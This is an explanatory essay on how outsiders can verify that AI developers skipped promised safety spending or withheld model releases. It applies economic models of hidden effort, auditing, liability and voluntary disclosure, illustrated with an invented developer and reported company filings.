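# Verifying what an AI developer did not do: skipped safety spending and withheld releases

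## What has to be verified, and why omissions leave few traces

Verification, in AI governance, means checking from outside whether an AI developer's account of its own conduct is true. Much of this work concerns things a developer did, such as training a model or putting it on sale. It is harder to verify omissions, which are costly or consequential actions that a developer could have taken but did not. A developer may skip safety spending by not giving safety work the money, staff time or computing power that it promised, that the law required or that prudence called for. Or it may withhold a release by keeping a finished model from the public, or from some users, temporarily or permanently. A verifier is anyone outside the developer's management who tries to check such things, such as a regulator, auditor, rival, investor or journalist.

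The developers in question build frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known. Most outside assessments of such companies rely on public information and public products. Brundage and colleagues consider these assessments valuable but too limited, because someone who reads a published test result can rarely tell the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or left out a bad finding.

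### Where the chips, the staff and the time go

Developers train and run frontier AI models on specialised chips. Their use of these chips, called compute, is usually counted in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute among three uses. The first is inference, which means running models to answer customers' questions, write code and do other paid work. The second is capability research, which trains stronger models and looks for better training methods. The third is safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm. In an earlier paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety research includes alignment, which tries to give models the aims their developers intended; interpretability, which studies how models work internally; and evaluation, which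 tests what models can and will do.

The shares for capability research (*x*), safety (*s*) and customers (*i*) add up to one, so *s* can rise only if *x* or *i* falls. Gan assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. His model covers an imagined 18-month run from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything. If the developer doubled safety's share to 10 percent by taking five percentage points from capability research, then by his formulas it would finish the run a little over half a month late, but its safety researchers would learn roughly a fifth faster. A developer that fears a rival may well give more weight to the delay than to the faster safety research.

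If the five points come from customers instead, the cost is lost sales. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) goes through the figures from the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. At most 27 percent of that, $2.38 billion, went to serving paying customers, who brought in $16.29 billion, or nearly seven dollars for each dollar of compute spent on them. The last dollar surely earns less than the average one, but Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more compute than it had. Moving a chip from customers to safety research therefore gives up revenue that the company could probably have collected.

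Staff and time involve much the same tradeoff. An engineer who can find flaws in a training method can often improve the method too, so assigning her to safety testing means losing some capability work. An extra month of testing before a release gives competitors time to sell something better.

Compute is the easiest of these resources to count, but a small share for safety does not prove neglect. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research and development compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that the company added that safety research often needs less compute than training very large models. A team that mostly reads transcripts and discusses test design may do good work with very few chips.

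### Acts and omissions

An act usually involves other people, and they keep records of it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee while the capacity comes online. Outsiders know the price because SpaceX disclosed it in a securities filing, which Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted on his blog. The figure would have come out even if Anthropic had kept silent. Training a large model leaves similar evidence, such as invoices for chips and electricity, the engineers who worked on it, and eventually a model that people can use.

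A safety test that was never run produces no invoice. The developer gives the chips other work, so the data centre's power consumption looks the same from outside. The product is also weak evidence of whether the test was run. Suppose a two-week test would find a serious flaw in one model out of twenty. In the other nineteen cases, a developer that skips the test releases the same model it would have released after testing, but two weeks earlier. Economists call this kind of effort "hidden action", because the party relying on it cannot observe it directly, and they call the resulting problem "moral hazard".

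Anthropic's first Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models posed, was published in February 2026 and omitted a gap in the company's safeguards. At the time, contractors who chatted with its models to produce human feedback were doing so without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web covered this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk in that month from very low to low. Every sentence in the February report could have been accurate, and a reader still would not have learned of the gap from it, whether somebody had decided to leave the filters off or nobody had thought of them.

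Accuracy and completeness are separate properties of a record, and verifying an omission depends mostly on completeness. One genuine document can establish that a test took place, but to establish that none did, a verifier needs access to every place a record could be, and some assurance that there are no others. An empty folder could mean that nobody ran the test, or that somebody ran it but never wrote it up, wrote it up on another team's server, or wrote it up in a file that the company considers too sensitive to show.

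### Two opposite problems

A developer that skips safety work wants the omission to go unnoticed, so the verifier has to detect it. The error to worry about is a miss, in which an inspector reads the files, finds nothing wrong and approves a company that skipped the work.

A developer that withholds a model usually wants people to believe it did, and will volunteer the information. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Gan notes that in the same filing, the company wrote that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. The verifier has to confirm such claims and guard against overclaiming. A developer can overclaim without lying, since a model can also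 come out late because it still has bugs or because the company lacks the chips to serve it. A chip shortage is plausible at any developer whose customers already want more compute than it can offer. Nothing in the filing suggests that Anthropic's real reasons differed from the ones it gave, but an investor who has only the filing cannot tell whether they did.

The evidence a verifier receives also depends on the developer's motive. A developer with something to hide hands over too little, while one that wants credit may hand over a great deal but choose all of it itself. In the second case, the verifier has to ask what the developer left out.

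### Internal use and public release

Calling a model "withheld" also requires specifying from whom. Between the end of training and a public launch, a developer can let its own staff use the model, then give selected partners access, and it can stop at either stage for as long as it likes. A model that has never been released to the public may be in use all day inside the company.

Such use is now a large part of how Anthropic does research. In September 2026 the company reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90 percent of the work, including that 26 percent, Claude did at least large chunks under close human direction.

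Withholding a model from the public removes some risks and leaves others. Criminals cannot buy access to it, but Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never deploys it to outside users, so they want audits to cover internal deployment. Withholding a model also may not slow the developer down, and development could even speed up. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use. At a company run that way, chips that would have served the new model to customers can go to capability research, and the new model can help with that research.

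Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI systems speed up AI development, and that answering the question requires internal evidence. Anthropic's own evidence has not settled it. The company estimated that its models' boost to staff productivity would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses the staff's use of Claude Mythos, disputes this estimate, and its author guesses that a fivefold speed-up of the staff's work would be enough.

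Outsiders with access to a developer can verify more, but only up to a point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed Anthropic's researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap, but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check.

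### Four questions to ask of any claim

A claim about an omission, whether an accusation or a boast, breaks down into four questions:

1. Was there a definite commitment or duty?
2. Did the omission occur?
3. What would have happened otherwise?
4. What was the reason?

Larkfield, an invented developer, owns 100,000 chips. In January it promises to give 10 percent of its compute to safety research. In the autumn it announces that it has held back a finished model for two months for safety reasons.

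The January promise is ambiguous. If all the chips run all year, they supply 876 million chip-hours, and a tenth of that is 87.6 million. If Larkfield meant a tenth of its research compute, and research takes 60 percent of the chips, it promised only 52.6 million. If it meant a tenth of the chips it owned in January, and it owns twice as many by December, the promise covers only 5 percent of the fleet by then. This last reading is realistic, because OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent covered the compute the company had secured to date. Unless Larkfield also had a written rule about when to hold a model back, it had no obligation to delay the release, and the verifier can test only the announcement.

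To find out whether Larkfield fell short, a verifier needs to know what its chips were used for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier companies to track compute meticulously because it costs so much, and identifies sorting it by purpose as the main difficulty. Anthropic, according to Gan, plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its safety estimate for July relied on best-effort labels. A developer therefore probably knows how much compute it used more precisely than what it used it for. Some work is also hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. If three of Larkfield's ten percentage points went to such work, the company would report 10 percent and a sceptic would count 7. For the withheld model, the verifier has to learn whether it was really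 finished in the summer and who was using it in the meantime.

The third question is what the developer would have done anyway, the counterfactual baseline. If Larkfield would have spent 8 percent on safety without any promise, because customers will not buy a model that misbehaves, the promise added two percentage points. If six weeks of the two-month delay went to fixing ordinary bugs, restraint accounts for less than three weeks. No log records either baseline directly, so the verifier has to infer it from earlier budgets, from release plans that predate the announcement, or from what similar companies did.

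Larkfield's reasons matter more for the delay than for the spending. If it spent 6 percent after promising 10, it broke the promise whatever its motives, although a regulator would treat the shortfall differently if half the safety team had resigned than if Larkfield had moved the chips to paying customers. The claim about the delay is almost entirely about the reason, since a two-month delay to prevent misuse would look the same from outside as a two-month wait for more chips. Larkfield's managers may have both feared that criminals would misuse the model and lacked the spare capacity to serve it. If asked separately a year later, they might honestly give different reasons.

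## Economic models of hidden effort and auditing

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, can save $50 million a year by skipping safety tests it promised to run, and nobody outside the company can see whether it runs them. Economists usually describe such a situation in terms of an agent, who does the work and bears its cost, and a principal, who relies on the work but cannot watch it. Larkfield is the agent, and the principal could be a regulator, an investor or a customer. Most of the models come from the study of insurance, employment and arms control, so some of their assumptions fit an AI company better than others.

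### Pay and penalties when effort is hidden

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, assumed that an agent privately chooses how much effort, *a*, to make. Effort and luck together produce an outcome, *x*, that both parties can see, such as a harvest. If the principal could also see the effort, the contract could simply penalise too little of it. Otherwise pay can depend only on *x*, and the agent, who dislikes risk, has to bear some of the luck. The best contract satisfies

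G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here *s(x)* is the agent's share of the outcome, and G′ and U′ are the values that the principal and the agent place on one more dollar. The probability of the outcome, given the effort, is f(x, a), and f_a is the change in that probability when effort rises slightly. λ and μ are constants, and Holmstrom proved that μ is positive. If μ were zero, the parties would split the risk in the way that suited them best. The last term moves pay away from that split, so the agent gets more after outcomes that effort makes more likely and less after outcomes that effort makes less likely. The adjustment is larger when the outcome is stronger evidence about effort.

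The main result is that a second signal can make both parties better off if and only if it carries information about effort that the outcome does not. In one example, a repairman maintains a machine that can also fail because of a part he doesn't control. Paying him only by how long the machine runs punishes him for bad luck, so finding out which part broke improves the contract. Even a very noisy signal helps if it costs nothing to collect. A staff roster, a chip log or a dated test report is therefore worth using for Larkfield's regulator, even if none of them is conclusive. But the agent in this model chooses only how much effort to put in, so the model does not cover an agent who neglects the machine and works on making the evidence look good.

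An accident record is informative in Holmstrom's sense, but only weakly. Suppose skipping the tests raises the chance of a serious accident from 1 percent a year to 2 percent. The probability of ten years without an accident is then 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, for a company that runs the tests and 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7 percent, for one that skips them. The likelihood ratio, the second probability divided by the first, is about 0.90. A verifier who initially saw a 30 percent chance that Larkfield was skipping its tests would still see a 28 percent chance after ten accident-free years. Halving the odds would take about 68 accident-free years, which is much longer than any AI company has existed.

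An accident would double the odds that Larkfield skipped its tests, but that only raises the probability from 30 to 46 percent, so Larkfield would still more likely than not have run them. Even so, most of the incentive has to come from what the contract does after an accident, because when the yearly risk is 1 percent, the ratio f_a/f is 99 times as large after an accident as after a quiet year, with the opposite sign. The contract should therefore raise pay slightly in quiet years and impose a huge penalty after an accident. Skipping the tests adds one percentage point of risk, so if Larkfield cares only about expected profit, the penalty has to reach $5 billion to offset a saving of $50 million a year.

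### Measured and unmeasured safety work

A regulator that does not want to wait for accidents can reward things it can count every year, such as completed tests or chip-hours recorded as safety work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed how such rewards can go wrong when an agent divides effort among several tasks. The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

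With two tasks, of which the principal can measure only the first, the best reward per unit of measured work is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the benefit of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the benefit of a little more unmeasured work. The C terms describe how the agent's costs rise with each kind of work, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. The denominator equals one when measurement is perfect, and it shrinks the reward when the agent dislikes risk (*r*) and the measurement is noisy (σ²).

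Suppose an extra hour of standard testing is worth 1, and an extra hour of searching for dangers those tests miss is worth 2. If each added hour of testing displaces 24 minutes of that search, the best reward for an hour of testing is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it displaces half an hour, the best reward is zero, even though the regulator can count the tests perfectly. If it displaces more than half an hour, a reward for testing makes Larkfield less safe.

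Holmstrom and Milgrom also described a case in which a flat fee is best. A homeowner can easily tell whether a building contractor finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job that lacks any of these is worthless. A bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to neglect the rest, so the homeowner should offer none. This result assumes the contractor does some good work without a bonus. Many safety researchers probably would, but a company under pressure from rivals may not. If Larkfield would do no unmeasured safety work anyway, rewarding measured safety work would not displace any.

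The principal can also make competing work less attractive. Employers do this when they forbid staff to run private businesses during office hours, and a limit on capability research might similarly leave fewer other uses for engineers and chips. Splitting up jobs also helps, and the best split in the model gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the rest, with stronger performance pay for the first. A developer could judge its testing team by results and give its exploratory researchers fixed salaries and a protected budget. An outsider could then check that the budget exists but could learn little about how well the researchers spend it.

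### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Liability for harm does not favour one precaution over another, because the injurer owes the same amount after an accident whichever precaution was missing. But it can lead to too little care when the injurer cannot pay for all of the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models an injurer who chooses a level of care, *x*, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident causes harm ℓ, so the efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, and an injurer with very little may take no care at all.

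Shavell compared two rules. Under strict liability the injurer pays whenever it causes an accident, and under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose an accident at Larkfield would do $10 billion of damage. The tests are worth running, since they cost $50 million a year and prevent $100 million a year of expected harm. Under strict liability, skipping them raises the annual chance that Larkfield loses everything it owns from 1 percent to 2 percent, so it will run them only if it owns at least $5 billion. Under negligence, Larkfield isn't liable if it runs the tests. Skipping them therefore raises that chance from zero to 2 percent, and it will run them if it owns at least $2.5 billion.

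Negligence does better here because the court in the model knows how much care the injurer took. A real court would have to establish that a test never happened, perhaps years later and from whatever records Larkfield kept. Strict liability needs no such finding and is the only arrangement in this group that can deter an omission nobody observes, but it fails for companies that can't afford to pay the damages.

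Insurance reintroduces the observation problem. If insurers can observe care and set premiums accordingly, injurers who dislike risk and have enough assets buy full cover and take efficient care. If insurers cannot, such injurers buy partial cover and usually take the wrong amount of care. Shavell's example is a nuclear utility whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains its operators. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe care and weaken it when they cannot.

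### The inspection game

An audit can catch an omission before anything goes wrong. Game theorists began working on audits in the 1960s for arms control, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the models that followed. In these games, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules, and each side considers what the other is likely to do.

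Let *b* be the amount that Larkfield saves by skipping its tests, *p* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit finds the omission, and *F* the penalty. If Larkfield skips, it gains *b* and expects to lose p·d·F. If it cares only about expected profit, it will therefore run the tests when

p · d · F ≥ b

If a developer that skips safety work has a one-in-five chance of being audited, and the audit has a one-in-two chance of finding the omission, the overall chance of detection is one in ten. If skipping the work saves $50 million, the penalty must be $500 million for the expected penalty to equal the saving. California's SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million for a violation. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine is $100,000, or one five-hundredth of the saving, and the fine would be smaller than the saving even if detection were certain.

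But *F* includes everything Larkfield loses when an auditor catches it, and customers or investors may punish it more heavily than the law does. $500 million is about 3 percent of what Anthropic's customers paid in the first half of 2026, so a company of that size could lose as much from a fairly small drop in sales if its customers heard about the omission and cared.

The threshold also depends on whether Larkfield keeps the money it saved. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an arms-control game in which a state caught by inspectors loses its gain and also suffers the penalty. If a regulator could likewise make Larkfield run the tests late and at full cost, the condition would become p·d·(F + b) ≥ b, and a penalty of $450 million would be enough.

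So far the chance of an audit has been a given, but auditors choose too, and audits cost money. If Larkfield always ran its tests, the auditor would have no reason to look. If the auditor never looked, Larkfield would skip, which would give the auditor a reason to look again. No pair of fixed choices is stable. In equilibrium both sides act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its options. Let *c* be the cost of an audit, *v* the value to the auditor of catching an omission, and *q* the probability that Larkfield skips. Larkfield is indifferent when p·d·F = b, and the auditor is indifferent when q·d·v = c, so

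p* = b / (d · F) and q* = c / (d · v)

Suppose the penalty is $1 billion, the detection probability is still one half, an audit costs $2 million, and catching Larkfield is worth $40 million to the auditor. The auditor then audits one year in ten, and Larkfield skips one year in ten.

The formula for *q* does not include the penalty, so doubling the penalty to $2 billion halves the audit rate to 5 percent but does not change how often Larkfield skips. This result is known as the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which contains a game of this kind between a solver and an auditor, notes that the result holds only partly in the laboratory. Higher penalties reduce inspections there, but they also deter offenders more than the theory predicts.

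An auditor does better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. Suppose the law requires it to audit slightly more than 10 percent of companies each year, chosen at random, whatever it expects to find. Larkfield would then lose by skipping its tests, so it always runs them, and the auditing costs hardly more than before. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership by the inspector. The commitment is hard to keep, because an auditor that never finds anything will come under pressure to spend its budget on something else.

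### What a clean audit proves

The audit rate and the penalty affect whether Larkfield skips its tests. What a completed audit proves depends mainly on the detection probability. Imagine 100 companies like Larkfield, of which 30 have skipped their tests, and an auditor who finds half of the real omissions and never raises a false alarm. The auditor catches 15 companies and passes the other 15, along with the 70 that ran their tests. Of the 85 clean reports, 15 belong to companies that skipped, or about 18 percent. In general, a clean report reduces a prior suspicion π to

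π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

A fall from 30 percent to 18 is modest, but the 68 years without an accident lower the suspicion by the same amount, since both halve the odds. To bring the suspicion below 5 percent with one audit, the auditor would have to find about 88 percent of real omissions.

Repeated audits can make up for a low detection probability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a deficient one 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent, in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or 69 percent, over three yearly audits. The 69 percent figure is correct only if the audits are independent. If the auditor misses Larkfield's omission because Larkfield never hands over the relevant records, the second and third audits will probably miss it too, and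 three clean reports will be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

False alarms make both clean reports and accusations less reliable. If the auditor wrongly accuses one in ten of the companies that ran their tests, a company with a clean report still has a 19 percent chance of having skipped them, and an accusation is correct only 68 percent of the time. The auditor can demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but will then miss more real omissions. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, the inspector faces this tradeoff when choosing the false alarm rate, since a lower rate means more misses. The choice is awkward for skipped safety work because a missing record may be the only evidence, and honest companies lose records too.

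### Checking at random

Auditors can also save money by checking only some of companies' claims. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm whose return depends on luck and is visible only to the firm. An investor can learn the return through an audit, which is costly but never wrong. In the best contract without random audits, the firm promises a fixed payment, and nobody audits it as long as it pays. When its return falls below a certain level, it asks for an audit and pays less, as a bankrupt company opens its books to creditors. A firm with a good return gains nothing by claiming a bad one, because the audit would reveal the true return.

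Townsend then showed that auditing every bad report can be wasteful. The investor can audit a random selection, and the threat of an audit still keeps the firm honest. Suppose Larkfield could avoid $50 million of promised safety spending by falsely reporting a chip shortage, and would lose $200 million if caught. If audits never err, auditing just over a quarter of such reports is enough to deter the lie. Holmstrom observed that with perfect checks and high enough penalties, even an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, which limits the penalty, so checks cannot be arbitrarily rare.

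In Townsend's model, the firm hides its luck rather than its effort, so the model applies better to a developer's excuse for missing a safety target than to a skipped test. It also assumes that audits are error-free, which is a strong assumption in either case.

Random checks also work only if the company cannot anticipate them. Avenhaus applied the inspection game to ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where a passenger who dodges the fare saves its price and the best checking rate is the fare divided by the fine. Munich's actual rate was close to that. In equilibrium the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus thought one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check could begin.

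An AI company can skip safety tests more easily if the auditor arrives in the same week every year. Larkfield could run its tests that week and skip them in the other 51. The date matters because some evidence disappears too quickly for the auditor to reconstruct the whole year from records, such as signs of whether staff read a test's transcripts or merely signed them off. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspections that the operator can observe, such as site visits, from remote surveillance, which it cannot. An operator that sees the inspectors come and go can time its violations around them.

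Auditors do best to announce how often they will inspect but keep the dates secret. They should also inspect most closely where the inspected party gains most from cheating, a result Avenhaus reports from arms-control models. At an AI developer, that probably means the weeks before a launch, when a test that runs long would delay sales.

### Models of AI safety investment

Recent models of safety spending by AI companies mostly leave out hidden effort. They focus on how much a developer will choose to invest, and assume that all the relevant parties can see the amount.

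*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. The businesses then negotiate fees with it, add safety training of their own, and compete for customers. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because the businesses keep part of the gain from its safety training. The businesses can pay more for a safer model only if they know it is safer. If the provider could hide its effort, it could skip the training and still charge for it, so underinvestment would probably be worse than Tsoy calculates. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors, such as bad advice to a customer, but not catastrophic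 risks.

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises safety investment, although a strict one may drive the provider out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak minimum can reduce that investment. In the simplest version of their model, a general-purpose developer brings a system to safety level β₀ at a cost of c₀β₀². A specialist then adapts it and raises its safety to β₁ at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The two share revenue of rβ₁.

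Suppose both cost factors are 1, *r* is 2, and the two companies split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5, and the product reaches a safety level of 1.0. If a rule requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.8, the general-purpose developer can invest nothing, because the specialist must still reach 0.8. The general-purpose developer earns 0.8 if it stops investing and 0.75 if it continues, so it stops, and the rule lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.8. A second minimum of 0.5 for the general-purpose developer would prevent this.

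Tsoy found no such backfiring and attributed the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost assumptions and their treatment of competition and bargaining. Neither model has been fitted to data on real companies, so the disagreement remains open. Both models assume that companies obey the minimum. The remedy proposed by Laufer and colleagues also requires the regulator to see the general-purpose developer's contribution separately from the specialist's, and a developer might hide that contribution.

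*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model. The operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data and the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect, with neither seeing the other's choice, as in an unannounced audit. The auditor still starts with a good deal of information, including the share of the data that the operator has to remove. For most voluntary safety promises, nobody outside the company knows as exactly what it has to do.

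Gan's model of compute allocation assumes a regulator that can directly set the shares for customers, capability research and safety research. It compares taking chips from customers with taking them from capability research when safety research needs more. Slowing capability research also delays the day when its chips become free to serve customers, so the better source depends on how many of those chips customers could use. With Gan's starting assumptions, the chips should come from customers if customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute once capability research is finished, and from capability research if they would receive less. Customers' share would jump from 45 to 95 percent, well above that threshold, if every capability research chip could switch to serving them at once, but it would stay at 45 percent if none could.

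The starting split of compute also matters. If a developer already gives more than 64 percent of its compute to capability research, cutting that share causes little delay, and the developer gives up less by taking compute from research than from customers, however much customers could use. Anthropic would be above Gan's 64 percent threshold if all the compute that did not serve paying customers, at least 73 percent by cost according to its accounts, went to capability research. Some of that compute presumably went to safety research and ordinary internal use, so Anthropic's margin over the threshold is smaller than it looks.

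If one accepts the assumed risks, moving compute from customers to safety research could greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe. In the main scenario, the chance falls from 75 percent to 51 percent. With a starting chance of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Customers would give up services worth about two months of normal use. Most of the extra safety work should come early, when customers have less to lose and the knowledge can reduce every later risk. These percentages follow from judgments about risk that Gan took as inputs and are not estimates of the actual danger.

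There is no such benefit if a developer reports the safety share without delivering it. Gan acknowledges that enforcement requires seeing how compute is used, and cloud providers can tell training from serving customers more easily than anyone can tell safety research from capability research. A verifier could notice chips moving from customers to research without knowing which kind of research received them. If the chips were supposed to move from capability research to safety research, the verifier might see only a change in how the work is labelled.

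A developer would be strongly tempted to change only the label on its spending. Five percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was about $450 million. If a developer promised to spend that much on safety and faced the same one-in-ten chance of detection as Larkfield, the penalty would have to reach about $4.5 billion to make skipping the work unprofitable.

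## Models of what disclosure, silence and restraint reveal

An auditor has to search for what a developer did, but a developer with a good record may disclose it voluntarily. Larkfield would want customers and regulators to know if it gave 10 percent of its compute to safety research, but not if it gave 2 percent. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under strict conditions, this difference in motive is enough to reveal every developer's figure without an audit. AI developers meet few of those conditions.

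### Why silence can be damning

Suppose three developers give 2, 6 and 10 percent of their compute to safety research. Outsiders know the three figures but not which developer has which. Each developer wants outsiders to think its share is high. Publishing the share costs nothing, and anyone can check a published figure.

If all three keep quiet, outsiders can only assume the average, 6 percent, for each. That underrates the developer with 10 percent, so it publishes. Outsiders now know that the two silent developers have 2 and 6 percent, and they assume 4 percent for each. That underrates the developer with 6 percent, so it publishes too. Only one developer is still silent, and outsiders can work out that its share is 2 percent.

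Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it works even when there is only one seller and buyers have never dealt with it before. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller guarantees at least six apples, the box must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have guaranteed seven. A seller who guarantees nothing must have an empty box. By the same reasoning, if a developer reports "at least 5 percent", outsiders should assume the figure is exactly 5 percent.

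Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. If AI developers were in this position, a law against false statements would be enough to make them publish their safety spending, without a law requiring them to disclose it.

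### Why developers can stay silent anyway

Outsiders may not know whether a developer has the figure at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One answer, given in Smith's Stanford lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that some managers lack the information and cannot prove that they lack it. Outsiders then can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no information.

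Suppose a developer's safety share is equally likely to be 2, 6 or 10 percent, and there is a 40 percent chance that it has never worked the share out. If it is silent, there is a one-in-three chance that it is hiding a share of 2 percent and a two-in-three chance that it doesn't know its share, in which case the best guess is 6 percent. Outsiders should therefore assume about 4.7 percent. A developer that knows its share is 6 percent still publishes, but one that knows its share is 2 percent stays silent, and outsiders assume a share more than twice the real one. If the chance of ignorance were only 10 percent, outsiders would assume 3 percent.

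A silent developer may plausibly not know its safety share, since even Anthropic could only estimate its own. If a rule required developers to measure the share, silence would be stronger evidence that it was low, even if they didn't have to publish it. Without such a rule, a developer that suspects its share is low has a reason not to calculate it.

Publishing may also harm a developer, for example because rivals can infer its research plans from how it divides its chips. Smith presents a 1983 model of this problem by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia. In the three-developer example, suppose the harm is equivalent to a drop of three percentage points in outsiders' estimate of the developer's share. The developer with 10 percent can still gain by publishing. The one with 6 percent would end up with the equivalent of 3 percent if it published, so its choice depends on what outsiders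 would assume if it stayed silent. If they expect both of the lower two developers to stay silent, they assume 4 percent, and it stays silent. If they expect only the lowest to stay silent, they assume 2 percent, and it publishes.

Each expectation is self-fulfilling, so two industries with identical companies could settle into different disclosure habits. Smith proves that when a model of this kind has two such outcomes, some companies do better under the one with less disclosure and none does worse. In the example, the developers with 2 and 6 percent gain from a custom of silence, and the one with 10 percent loses nothing. AI developers may therefore be slow to start publishing even if each could bear the cost.

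Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. A developer that cares about its long-term reputation might publish a low safety share and explain it.

The most serious difficulty is that outsiders may be unable to check the figure. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A safety share, though a number like the diamond's weight, is closer to the doctor's claim if a developer that spends 2 percent can relabel other work as safety and report 10. Outsiders then learn nothing from that report or from a competitor's honest report of 10 percent.

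Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can verify both the seller's figures and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He then considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the seller's facts. The seller shows the best ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose Larkfield runs 20 safety tests, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Its three best scores will average about 90, although all 20 average about 50. A reader can correct for this selection only if they know how many tests were run.

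In Grossman's model, sellers whose buyers cannot check quality can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers distrust any seller who offers less than full cover, so essentially every seller offers full cover. The warranty protects buyers, but they never learn which cars are good. Larkfield could likewise promise to pay for any harm its models cause, and its customers might then not need to know how much testing it did. But as with any liability, Larkfield could pay only up to the value of its assets.

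### Signals that cost something

A developer's motive for withholding a model is even harder to document than the share of resources it devotes to safety. Outsiders can instead look at what the developer gave up by withholding the model. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such a sacrifice is informative, using the example of employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be.

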